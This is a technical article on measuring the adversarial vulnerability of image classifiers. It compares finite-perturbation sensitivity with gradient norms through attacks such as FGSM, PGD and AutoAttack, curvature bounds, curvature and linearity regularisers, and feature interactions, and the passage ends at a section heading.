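# Finite-perturbation sensitivity and gradient norms as measures of adversarial vulnerability

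## What do the two measures measure?

Adversarial vulnerability is the tendency of a machine-learning model to change its output when someone makes a small, deliberately chosen change to its input. The standard example is an image classifier that labels a photograph correctly until an attacker shifts each pixel by an amount no viewer would notice. Researchers measure this tendency in two main ways. Finite-perturbation sensitivity is how far the output moves when they apply concrete changes to the input. The gradient norm is the size of the vector of partial derivatives of the output with respect to the input, and it describes the effect of vanishingly small changes.

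The gradient norm is popular largely because computing it takes only one forward and one backward pass through a network, while a thorough search for damaging changes can take thousands of passes per input. Whether the gradient norm can replace finite-perturbation sensitivity depends on what each measures, and both terms cover several different quantities.

### Inputs, scores, losses and decisions

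A classifier takes an input x, a list of d numbers such as pixel intensities, and computes a score for each class. Its decision is the class with the highest score, and its margin is the highest score minus the second-highest. The decision jumps from one class to another, so it has no useful derivative. Developers therefore train on a loss, a smooth function that falls as the correct class's score rises relative to the others. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which converts the scores into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. In the formulas below, f is the number an evaluator chooses to track, which can be a score, a margin or a loss.

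A perturbation δ is a change to the input (the same definitions apply to changes in internal activations or weights). The perturbation budget ε is the largest size of δ that the attacker may use, measured in a norm the evaluator chooses. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is its largest entry in absolute value, so an ℓ∞ budget lets every pixel change by up to ε at once. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so under an ℓ2 budget a large change to one pixel limits how much the others can change. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, treats the norm and the budget as part of any robustness claim and does not treat either norm as a perfect model of human perception.

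The same ε also allows much larger perturbations under the ℓ∞ norm than under the ℓ2 norm. A perturbation that moves all d coordinates by ε has ℓ∞ length ε but ℓ2 length ε√d, and √d is about 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) suggests scaling ℓ2 budgets by √d for this reason.

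### How attackers search

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a single-step attack. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss at the input x, keeps only the sign of each entry, and adds ε times those signs to x. With ε = 0.25, on handwritten digits whose pixels run from 0 to 1, FGSM raised the error rate of a shallow classifier to 99.9%.

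Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step in smaller portions. After each move the attacker computes the gradient afresh at the new point, and if the accumulated perturbation has left the budget, brings it back to the nearest allowed point:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)) )

Here L is the loss, α is the step size and Π projects the input back into the budget. Although PGD stands for projected gradient descent, the attack increases the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used PGD to test and train networks in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Evaluators now commonly run it from several random starting points.

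*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines four attacks with fixed settings so that nobody has to tune them for each new model. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and maximise different losses. FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's decision. Square Attack tries random changes, using only the model's scores and no gradients. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. A model's robust accuracy is the share of inputs it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation budget.

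AutoAttack is still the standard tool of RobustBench, the field's reference benchmark, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks. However, the review *Auto-ART* (2026) describes the state of reliable evaluation as "contested and evolving".

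### Scores from concrete perturbations

The simplest finite score is the realised change for one perturbation,

f(x + δ) − f(x).

Computing the realised change for a perturbation δ takes one subtraction and no theory, but the result holds only for that δ. An evaluator can rely less on a single choice by averaging the size of the change over many perturbations, many inputs, or both.

Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2019), in *Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to Gabor Noise*, measured how networks' outputs on 5,000 photographs changed under two kinds of noise with the same ℓ∞ budget. They used 1,000 patterns of random pixel noise and 1,000 patterns of Gabor noise, which looks like regular stripes. For each pattern, they averaged the largest change in any class output over the photographs. The median for random noise was 19.3% on ResNet-50 and 13.9% on VGG-19. For Gabor noise, VGG-19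 had the higher median, at 39.1% against 37.7% for ResNet-50. That gap is small, but the reversal is clearer in the share of changed decisions, which was 25.8% on ResNet-50 and 21.0% on VGG-19 for random noise, and 46.8% and 55.5% for Gabor noise. An average therefore ranks models only relative to the perturbations included in it.

The largest change within the budget does away with the chosen set:

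max |f(x + δ) − f(x)| over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Most of the literature tries to measure this quantity or its counterpart for decisions, and an average over random noise can be a poor guide to it. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that zero-mean noise has, in expectation, no effect on a linear score because the contributions of the coordinates cancel, whereas an attacker chooses the sign of each coordinate's change so that the contributions add up. As a control, they trained a network on images with random noise of size ε on every pixel. It still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise, which is only a slight improvement.

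An evaluator can also measure the smallest perturbation that flips the decision. This score needs no budget, and a low value means a vulnerable input. It depends on both how fast the scores move and the margin, but the largest change in a loss reflects the margin only indirectly. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues distinguish "adversarial vulnerability", the probability that some perturbation within the budget changes the decision, from "adversarial damage", the average rise in the loss. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) ran PGD on small networks that classify images of clothing and found similar average loss curves in networks whose robust accuracy differed substantially. The study is small and covers only one architecture, but it shows that a realised change in the loss can fail to reveal a difference in decisions.

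The largest change and the smallest flipping perturbation are both computationally hard to find exactly for a neural network, so evaluators search for them with attacks. Any perturbation that an attack finds proves that the worst case is at least that bad. A failed attack proves very little, since the search may have missed a better perturbation. An attack therefore gives a lower bound on the largest change, and an upper bound on robust accuracy and on the size of the smallest flipping perturbation.

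The bound may be tight for some networks and loose for others. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is decent evidence that other gradient-based searches would not do much better on those networks, though they concede that isolated, much worse points could exist. In Croce and Hein's tests, however, one defended model kept 89.48% accuracy under one of the two PGD versions and 0% under the full AutoAttack bundle. For 48 of 49 models without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 of them the drop exceeded ten percentage points. Croce and Hein still offer it only as a "minimal test". To bound the worst case from the other side, an evaluator needs a certificate, which is a mathematical proof that no perturbation within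 the budget changes the decision. Zhao notes that certificates are often conservative.

### What the gradient norm measures

Write g for the gradient of f at x. For a small perturbation, the Taylor expansion gives

f(x + δ) = f(x) + g·δ + terms that shrink faster than δ.

The first-order prediction leaves out the higher-order terms, so the predicted change for a given δ is g·δ = g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …, with one product for each coordinate. The attacker wants the δ within the budget that makes this sum as large as possible.

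Under an ℓ∞ budget, each δᵢ can take any value between −ε and ε regardless of the others. The product gᵢδᵢ is then at most ε|gᵢ|, and it reaches that value when δᵢ has size ε and the sign of gᵢ. Adding up the coordinates gives

max g·δ = ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + …) = ε‖g‖₁.

The maximising perturbation is exactly the FGSM step.

Under an ℓ2 budget, a larger change to one coordinate leaves less of the budget for the others. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives g·δ ≤ ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε‖g‖₂, with equality when δ points along the gradient, δ = εg/‖g‖₂.

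To first order, an attack of size ε can raise the loss by at most ε times the dual norm of the loss gradient g (Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, Lemma 2). The dual norm is the largest value of g·δ over all perturbations δ of size at most 1. By Hölder's inequality, the dual of the ℓp norm is the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1, so the gradient is measured in the ℓ1 norm for an ℓ∞ budget and in the ℓ2 norm for an ℓ2 budget.

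They warn that the first-order approximation becomes exact only for infinitesimal perturbations. For finite ones, the dropped terms, mainly curvature (the rate at which the gradient itself changes), may dominate, although the first-order term prevailed in their own experiments. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports significantly more nonlinearity along FGSM directions than along random ones, so the warning applies in the direction an attacker would take. Unlike the result of an attack, the first-order prediction is an estimate that can be too high or too low, since the linearisation error, the realised change minus the prediction, can be positive or negative.

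### A linear example

Let f(x) = w·x, with w = (3, −1, 2) and ε = 0.1. The gradient is w at every input and the Taylor expansion has no higher-order terms, so the first-order prediction is exact for a perturbation δ of any size.

The ℓ∞ attacker chooses δ = (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) and gains 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.6, which is 0.1 times the ℓ1 norm of w. The ℓ2 attacker moves along w, with δ ≈ (0.080, −0.027, 0.053), and gains 0.1 × √14, about 0.37. The perturbation δ = (0.1, 0.1, −0.1) is just as large as the ℓ∞ attacker's choice, but the realised change is 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.

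The product g·δ gives both the 0 and the 0.6 exactly, so the gradient is not in error. The mismatch comes from comparing the gradient norm, which describes the worst case, with the change realised in a single case. A second linear function, with weights (4, 0, 0), shows that such mismatches can also reverse an ordering.

| Measure at ε = 0.1 | w = (3, −1, 2) | w = (4, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Realised change for δ = (0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 0 | 0.4 |
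| Average size of change when every coordinate moves by ±0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Largest change, ℓ∞ budget (ε × ℓ1 norm) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Largest change, ℓ2 budget (ε × ℓ2 norm) | 0.37 | 0.4 |

The function with weights (3, −1, 2) is more vulnerable than the other against an ℓ∞ attacker but less vulnerable in all the other rows. An evaluator who states an ℓ∞ budget but reports the ℓ2 norm of the gradient ranks the two functions in the wrong order, even though both are linear. The finite score and the gradient norm coincide only when both refer to the worst case, in matching norms, at the same budget.

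The two measures must also refer to the same output. For a linear classifier that decides by the sign of the score w·x, Zhao gives the exact size of the smallest perturbation that flips the decision, which is |w·x| divided by the dual norm of w. With w = (3, −1, 2) and an ℓ∞ attacker, the dual norm is 6, so an input with score 0.5 flips at 0.5/6, about 0.083, and an input with score 0.9 flips at 0.15. A perturbation budget of 0.1 is therefore enough to flip the first input but not the second, although the gradient norm of the score is 6 at both.

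### Predicting size and ranking

An evaluator may want a measure to predict how far the output will move, or only to rank models, inputs or components by vulnerability. A measure can rank them correctly even when its predictions are far off. Suppose the first-order predictions for three models are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and a strong attack finds changes of 0.5, 1.1 and 2.4. The predictions are too small by factors of 2.5 to 4, so they would be useless to an engineer who has to keep the output within a tolerance. But they put the models in the same order as the attack does, so Kendall's τ is 1 (τ is a rank correlation, equal to the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs).

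Accurate predictions can still rank models in the wrong order. If the predicted changes for two models are 0.50 and 0.51 and the realised changes are 0.52 and 0.50, both predictions are within 4% of the realised values, but τ is −1.

Even when the linearisation error is large, the gradient norm ranks models correctly if the realised change always increases with it, whether or not the relationship is linear. The ranking can go wrong when the error differs between two models by enough to close the gap between their predicted changes. That depends on the shape of the functions and the size of the gap.

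## How does nonlinearity separate the realised change from the gradient's prediction?

A gradient describes a function at a single point x, but a finite perturbation moves the input through other points, where the gradient may differ. The linearisation error comes entirely from those differences.

### The gradient along the path

Move the input in a straight line from x to x + δ, and let s be the fraction of the way covered, from 0 to 1. At each point the output changes at the rate ∇f(x + sδ)·δ. Adding up these rates over the whole path gives the realised change exactly:

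f(x + δ) − f(x) = ∫₀¹ ∇f(x + sδ)·δ ds.

The realised change is the average gradient along the path, multiplied by δ. The first-order prediction uses the gradient at the start of the path instead, so the linearisation error is the average gradient minus the starting gradient, multiplied by δ.

As t moves from 0 to 0.1, the slope of the function B(t) = t + 10t², which is 1 + 20t, rises steadily from 1 to 3. The average slope is 2, so the realised change in B is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, whereas the starting slope of 1 predicts a change of only 0.1.

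How large the error can get depends on the curvature. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of f, and its largest eigenvalue in absolute value is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change as the input moves. Let M be an upper bound on that rate along the whole path. After a fraction s of the path the input has travelled a distance s‖δ‖, so the gradient has changed by at most Ms‖δ‖ (all lengths here are ℓ2 norms). Multiplying by ‖δ‖ and averaging over s, whose mean is ½, gives

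|linearisation error| ≤ ½M‖δ‖².

For B, M is 20, so the bound at t = 0.1 is ½ × 20 × 0.01 = 0.1, which equals the error found above.

The predicted change grows in proportion to the size of the perturbation, while the bound on the error grows with its square, so the gradient is reliable for small enough perturbations. How small depends on the function. The bound guarantees an error within 10% of the worst-case prediction if ε is at most 0.2 times the gradient norm divided by M, which is only 0.01 for B.

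### When gradient norms rank two functions correctly

Suppose an evaluator compares functions A and B under an ℓ2 budget ε. Let g_A and g_B be their gradient norms, with g_A > g_B, and let M_A and M_B bound their curvature everywhere within ε of the input, since an attacker may move in any direction.

An attacker who moves a distance ε along A's gradient has a predicted gain of g_Aε and loses at most ½M_Aε² of it to curvature. The largest change in A is therefore at least g_Aε − ½M_Aε². By the same bound, no perturbation within the budget changes B by more than g_Bε + ½M_Bε². A is certain to be the more vulnerable function if its guaranteed minimum exceeds B's maximum. Dividing through by ε turns this into

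g_A − g_B > ½(M_A + M_B)ε.

So the gap between the gradient norms has to exceed the average of the two curvature bounds times the budget.

Let A(t) = 2t, keep B(t) = t + 10t², and start both at t = 0. The gradient norms are 2 and 1, so the gradient ranks A as more vulnerable at every budget ε. A has zero curvature and B has curvature 20, so the condition becomes 1 > 10ε, or ε < 0.1. At ε = 0.05, the largest changes are 0.1 for A and 0.075 for B, which matches the gradient's ranking. At ε = 0.1, where the condition stops holding, both are 0.2. At ε = 0.2, they are 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, so B is more vulnerable.

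The condition is generally conservative. If A were 2t + 10t², it would exceed B by t at every positive t and the gradient would always rank them correctly, yet the condition would guarantee the order only up to ε = 0.05. This is because the condition assumes the worst case, in which curvature lowers A and raises B, whereas here it raises both equally. When the condition fails, the gradient ranking may be right or wrong, and only a measurement at the stated budget can show which.

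The smallest flipping perturbation can reverse in the same way. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, approximated the loss by a quadratic function and asked how far an input must move before the loss rises by the amount c at which the decision flips. With g the gradient at x and λ ≥ 0 the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the distance is at least

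(‖g‖/λ) · (√(1 + 2λc/‖g‖²) − 1).

For fixed ‖g‖ and c, this distance shrinks as λ grows. The formula is exact for B, and with c = 0.6 it gives (√25 − 1)/20 = 0.2, while the gradient alone predicts 0.6/1 = 0.6. A flips at 0.3, as its gradient predicts. An evaluator relying on gradients would call B twice as hard to flip as A, but B flips at a smaller distance.

Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, extended the one-variable bound to derivatives of every order and pointed out that the output change at a fixed perturbation size combines their effects. For example, A and B both change by 0.2 at t = 0.1, A because it is steep and B because it bends. A finite score measured only at that size cannot distinguish them, but the gradient or a second measurement at another size can.

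### Upward curvature, saturation and thresholds

B curves upward, so its slope grows along the path and the gradient understates the change. Two other shapes often cause larger errors.

The gradient can overstate vulnerability when a function saturates, meaning that it rises steeply and then levels off. A predicted probability must eventually level off because it cannot exceed 1. One example of a saturating function is 0.15·tanh(20t), where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. Its slope at t = 0 is 3, so the first-order prediction of the change at t = 0.1 is 0.3. The realised change is only 0.145, and no perturbation can push it past 0.15.

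A threshold just beyond x has the opposite effect. The function 20·max(0, t − 0.03) is flat until t = 0.03, then rises with slope 20. Its slope at t = 0 is 0, so the gradient predicts no change, yet by t = 0.1 the function has risen by 20 × 0.07 = 1.4. No finite M exists because the slope jumps at t = 0.03. Rounding off the corner over a distance of 0.001 would only reduce M to about 20,000, so the ranking condition would still be useless at any realistic budget.

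| Function | Slope at t = 0 | Largest change, ε = 0.02 | Largest change, ε = 0.1 | Largest change, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15·tanh(20t) | 3 | 0.057 | 0.145 | 0.150 |
| 2t | 2 | 0.040 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| t + 10t² | 1 | 0.024 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 20·max(0, t − 0.03) | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | 3.4 |

With a budget of ε = 0.02, the gradient's predictions rank the four functions in the same order as the realised changes (Kendall's τ = 1). With ε = 0.2 and the same functions and starting point, the predicted order is the exact reverse of the realised order (τ = −1).

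All four have a single input variable. With many inputs, the effect of changing them together can also differ from the sum of the effects of changing each one separately, which is another source of error.

### Why piecewise-linear networks still have linearisation error

Many networks use the ReLU activation, max(0, z), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The class scores of such a network are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions within which every score is a linear function of the input. The Hessian of a score is therefore zero at almost every point, but this does not justify setting M to zero. A perturbation can cross into a region where the score has a different gradient, which can make the prediction from the original gradient wrong.

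The gradient predicts the change exactly only while the perturbation stays inside one linear region. When the input crosses into another region, some neuron switches on or off and the gradient jumps. The path identity still holds, and the average gradient is the sum of the regions' gradients, each weighted by the share of the path in that region. For example, the threshold function is a ReLU network with one hidden neuron. On the path to t = 0.1, the slope is 0 for the first 30% and 20 for the remaining 70%, so the average gradient is 14 and the change is 1.4.

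A large network has many such boundaries, and the small jumps in slope can add up to a close approximation of a smooth curve. Suppose a piecewise-linear function starts with slope 1 and its slope increases by 0.2 every 0.01. At t = 0.1 it has risen by 0.19, almost the same as B, although its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the corners. If the tracked output is a cross-entropy loss, it also curves inside each region, because the logarithm and the conversion of scores into probabilities are nonlinear.

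For this reason, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured curvature over a finite distance. They computed the gradient at x and at x + hz, where z is a unit vector and h is a chosen step size, and divided the difference by h. On the threshold function this gives 0 for h = 0.02 and 200 for h = 0.1. Both values are correct, but only a step comparable to the budget detects the kinks that an attacker can reach.

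### Curvature in trained networks

Adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify attacked versions of its training inputs correctly, makes networks more robust and more linear. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took a ResNet-18 trained normally on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, and trained it further on adversarial examples for 20 passes through the data. They then estimated all 3,072 eigenvalues of the input Hessian at 100 random test images. The original network had a few large eigenvalues and many small ones, and the large ones were much smaller after the extra training.

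Nonlinearity affects how much an attacker gains from recomputing the gradient. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 (four of the 255 brightness steps), the original network kept 38.0% accuracy against the single-step FGSM and 0.2% against 20 steps of PGD. The further-trained network, which is more linear, kept 61.0% and 56.9%. A single step therefore causes most of the accuracy loss in the more linear network, while in the original network the gradient at x is a poor guide to the worst perturbation within the budget.

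The same researchers measured how closely the gradient aligns with the direction of greatest curvature. The average cosine between the two was 0.43 in the original network and 0.90 after adversarial training, compared with about 0.02 for random directions in a space of the same dimension. Curvature therefore tends to be concentrated along the directions an attacker uses, which agrees with the greater nonlinearity that *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* found along FGSM directions. Testing linearity with random noise will therefore probably make a network look more linear than it is along those directions.

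### Training for local linearity

If adversarial training works by reducing curvature, then penalising curvature directly should give similar robustness. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this with curvature regularisation (CURE), which adds the penalty

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

to the training loss ℓ, with z along the signs of the gradient. The penalty takes two backward passes to compute, against around ten for a strong attack, and the network never trains on an adversarial example. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

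| Network and accuracy | Normal training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, robust | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| WideResNet-28×10, robust | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |
| WideResNet-28×10, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |

CURE recovers most of the gain, so reduced curvature looks like a cause of the robustness and not merely a side effect. The researchers suggest that higher-order effects or poorly chosen settings may account for the rest of the gain. They also checked that the result did not depend on PGD getting stuck. The larger network's robust accuracy fell only to 41.1% under 100 steps of PGD, and it was 44.5% under an attack that uses no gradients.

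Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, dropped the Hessian and used the linearisation error itself. Their local linearity measure is the largest error within the budget:

γ(ε, x) = max |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − ∇ℓ(x)·δ| over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Since the realised change is the gradient's prediction plus an error of at most γ, no δ within the budget can change the loss by more than |∇ℓ(x)·δ| + γ. This bound needs no second derivatives, so it holds whether the loss has kinks or curves smoothly. Computing γ requires a search, in this case 50 steps of PGD, so the measured γ is a lower bound on the true one, as with any attack.

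The error in the gradient's prediction of the loss, γ, depended on how many PGD steps were used in adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, γ was of the order of 10 for networks trained with one or two steps and of the order of 0.1 for those trained with four or more. Guessing uniformly among ten classes gives a cross-entropy loss of only about 2.3, so an error of 10 far outweighs any change the gradient could predict. Under a strong attack, the networks trained with one or two steps had 0% accuracy and the others about 46%. Training with one or two steps had made short gradient searches fail without making the networks robust, which is a form of gradient masking.

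The local linearity regulariser (LLR) adds two penalties to the training loss. The first is γ, the largest error in the gradient's linear prediction, which keeps that prediction accurate. The second is the size of the predicted change, ∇ℓ(x)·δ, at the perturbation δ where the error is largest, which keeps the predicted change small. Both seem necessary, because a steep linear function has γ = 0 and is still very vulnerable. This also resolves an apparent conflict between LLR, which encourages linearity, and Goodfellow and colleagues, who blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear. Linearity makes the change in loss predictable from the gradient, but the change is harmless only if the gradient is small.

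For cross-entropy, however, a small γ goes a long way towards ensuring a small gradient too. The loss curves in every direction that changes the scores relative to one another, so it can stay close to linear only if the scores barely move. Qin and colleagues prove that

|∇ℓ(x)·δ| ≤ √(2(γ + e)/p),

where p is the probability the model gives the correct class and e is the error of a quadratic approximation to the loss. With p = 0.9, γ = 0.01 and a negligible e, the predicted change is at most 0.15. They report that no such bound exists for loss functions in general. In practice, a network trained with the γ penalty alone and a two-step search kept 44.5% accuracy under their strongest attack, where two-step adversarial training had left 0%.

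Their comparison of methods on CIFAR-10 shows how linearity affects an evaluation. All three networks below use the same architecture with a smooth version of ReLU, and the perturbation budget is 8/255. The weak attack repeats the FGSM step 20 times, the strong one raises the score of the leading wrong class, and the strongest targets each wrong class in turn.

| Training | Weak attack | Strong attack | Strongest attack |
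|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 56.76% | 53.96% | 48.79% |
| LLR | 54.24% | 52.99% | 51.13% |
| CURE | 48.56% | 47.28% | 45.43% |

Adversarial training scores highest under the weak and strong attacks, but LLR scores highest under the strongest. LLR and CURE each lose about three points from the weakest attack to the strongest, compared with eight for adversarial training. Qin and colleagues attribute LLR's small loss to its linearised loss surface. If the loss were perfectly linear, one gradient step would find the worst perturbation. Finite-perturbation scores can therefore misrank models too, if the attack is too weak to find the worst perturbations for models with more curved loss surfaces.

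On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, LLR kept 47.0% accuracy at a budget of 4/255, against 39.7% for adversarial training. It needed two search steps per update instead of 30, and took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same hardware. At a budget of 16/255, LLR lost its accuracy advantage, keeping 6.1% against 6.3% for adversarial training, and its clean accuracy fell to 51.2%. Qin and colleagues suspect that this budget is too large, since the perturbed images visibly contained parts of other objects. The ImageNet scores come from only 1,000 test images.

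Later researchers mostly used linearity to fix specific problems in adversarial training. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that activation functions with low curvature largely prevent robust overfitting, where robust accuracy on new inputs falls as training continues. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) penalises the linearisation error at the FGSM perturbation to prevent catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse of robustness that can occur when a network trains on single-step attacks.

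*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) comes closest to supplying the M in the ranking condition. It bounds the curvature of a whole network using bounds on its layers, then uses the result to certify a radius within which the decision cannot change. If no layer can stretch distances, the network's bound is a sum of one term per layer. The bound must hold for every input, so it can be far larger than the curvature near a particular x.

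*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) measured linearity on 10,000 ImageNet photographs by adding two random perturbations to each, blending the two results, and comparing the loss on the blend with the same blend of the two separate losses. The mean squared error was about two orders of magnitude lower after either adversarial training or a penalty on the gradient norm than after normal training, so the typical error fell by a factor nearer ten. Adversarial training gave the lowest error, but the standard deviation of its squared error was about six times the mean, which suggests that a minority of inputs are far less linear than the average. The perturbations were random, so the loss may be less linear in the directions an attacker would choose.

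### How far the gradient stays stable

In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) prove that the gradient remains a good guide over a useful distance for convolutional networks with random weights, as they are before training. These networks apply the same small filters across the whole image. Each network produces one number, and the sign of that number is its decision.

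The argument combines three facts, each of which holds with high probability: the output at x is at most a constant a, the gradient norm at x is at least a constant C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance 2a/C of x. Suppose a step against the gradient is just long enough for the first-order prediction to be a fall of 2a. By the path identity, the realised fall is the average gradient along the step times the step's length, and this average is at most a third weaker than the gradient at x. The output therefore falls by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so its sign flips. For typical inputs, the step's length is of order ‖x‖/√d, where d is the number of input values, which is close to the smallest possible.

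The gradient is stable because the output depends only slightly on each of a very large number of neurons, so the changes in their individual slopes have little combined effect. The larger the image, the less the gradient changes. A prediction that is off by up to a third is easily accurate enough to find an adversarial example, but it is less reliable for ranking networks. The realised worst-case change can be anywhere from two thirds to four thirds of the prediction, so gradient norms are certain to rank two such networks correctly only if one norm is more than twice the other.

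The theorem also requires smooth activations and a fixed number of layers. Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that similar ideas would work for ReLU, but they have not proved it. The proof also does not cover trained networks, and the near-total gap between FGSM and PGD on the normally trained ResNet-18 suggests that training can destroy this stability.

Measurements at adversarial and noisy inputs also show that the loss is unusually flat around clean inputs. In *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020) found that the largest eigenvalues of the input Hessian were on average about ten times larger at adversarial versions of 1,024 CIFAR-10 images than at the originals, using a ResNet-18. In a separate test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the gradient norm of the loss rose smoothly as they added random noise to a clean image.

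Part of the difference may come from the attacks, since an attack that seeks the smallest perturbation stops just past the decision boundary, where probabilities change fastest. The bound M must still cover that region, because it has to hold over the whole budget. An evaluator who estimates M from clean inputs alone will therefore tend to set it too low and trust the gradient ranking at budgets where the ranking can already fail.

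## How do interactions between features change the result?

A feature is one input to a model, such as a pixel, a word or a sensor reading. The first-order prediction adds up one term per feature, so it treats the features as separate. But changing several features together can affect the output differently from the sum of the effects of changing each one alone, and this difference is called an interaction. For example, the word "bad" usually lowers the score a classifier gives a film review, but in "not bad" it can raise the score.

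### Splitting a joint change into parts

Suppose a perturbation changes several features. Write Δ(1) for the realised change when only feature 1 moves, Δ(12) when features 1 and 2 both move, and so on, with every other feature left at its original value. The single-feature effect of feature 1 is

φ₁ = Δ(1).

The pair effect is what remains of the joint change after subtracting both single effects:

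φ₁₂ = Δ(12) − Δ(1) − Δ(2).

The triple effect is what remains after subtracting all the single and pair effects, which simplifies to

φ₁₂₃ = Δ(123) − Δ(12) − Δ(13) − Δ(23) + Δ(1) + Δ(2) + Δ(3).

The same pattern of alternating signs, known as inclusion-exclusion, defines the effect of any larger group. The effects of all groups add up exactly to the full realised change. The decomposition uses no derivatives, so it also works for functions with kinks or jumps.

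Written out in terms of f, the pair effect takes four evaluations:

φ₁₂ = f(both changed) − f(only 1 changed) − f(only 2 changed) + f(neither changed).

*Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) calls this a discrete second-order finite difference. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a pair interaction as how much the presence of one feature changes the other's contribution. The two descriptions agree because the four terms can be regrouped as the effect of changing feature 1 after feature 2 has changed, minus the effect of changing feature 1 before feature 2 has changed.

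The link to the Hessian comes from the second-order Taylor expansion. With g for the gradient and H for the Hessian,

f(x + δ) − f(x) ≈ Σ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σ Hᵢᵢδᵢ² + Σ Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ,

where the last sum runs over each pair i < j once. If only feature i moves, every product with another feature's δ is zero, so φᵢ ≈ gᵢδᵢ + ½Hᵢᵢδᵢ². If i and j both move, the one extra term is Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ, which is therefore the pair effect to second order.

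The linearisation error therefore comes from both the diagonal and the off-diagonal terms of the Hessian, although the curvature bound treats it as a single quantity. A test that changes one feature by a finite amount detects the diagonal terms Hᵢᵢ but not the off-diagonal ones. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so its Hessian has 3,072 diagonal entries and about 4.7 million distinct off-diagonal ones.

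### Three small cases

The function f = x₁x₂ has gradient (x₂, x₁), which is (0, 0) at the point (0, 0), so the predicted change in f is zero when both features rise by 1. Raising either feature alone leaves f at 0 because the other feature is still 0. Raising both takes f from 0 to 1, and this change comes entirely from the interaction between the two features.

At (1, 1), the same function has gradient (1, 1), so the gradient predicts a change of −2 when both features are removed by setting them to 0. Removing either feature alone changes f by −1, as predicted. But this already makes the product zero, so removing the other feature does not change f further. The realised change is therefore −1, and the pair effect is −1 + 1 + 1 = 1.

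The function f = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ equals 1 if at least one of the two features is present. A review behaves like this if it contains two phrases and either is enough to make it positive. At (1, 1) the gradient is (1 − x₂, 1 − x₁) = (0, 0). Removing either feature alone leaves f at 1 because the other is still present, but removing both changes f by −1.

| Function and change | Gradient's prediction | Single effects | Pair effect | Realised change |
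|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂, from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁x₂, from (1, 1) to (0, 0) | −2 | −1 and −1 | 1 | −1 |
| x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, from (1, 1) to (0, 0) | 0 | 0 and 0 | −1 | −1 |

Interactions can therefore make the gradient's estimate too low or too high. The off-diagonal Hessian entry is 1 for the product and −1 for the other function. It gives the pair effect exactly in all three cases because neither function has terms above second order.

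In a ReLU network, an interaction between features can also be missing from the Hessian. The neuron max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) has zero gradient and zero Hessian at (0, 0). Raising either feature alone by 1 leaves the output at 0, but raising both by 1 increases it to 1.

### Limits of testing one feature at a time

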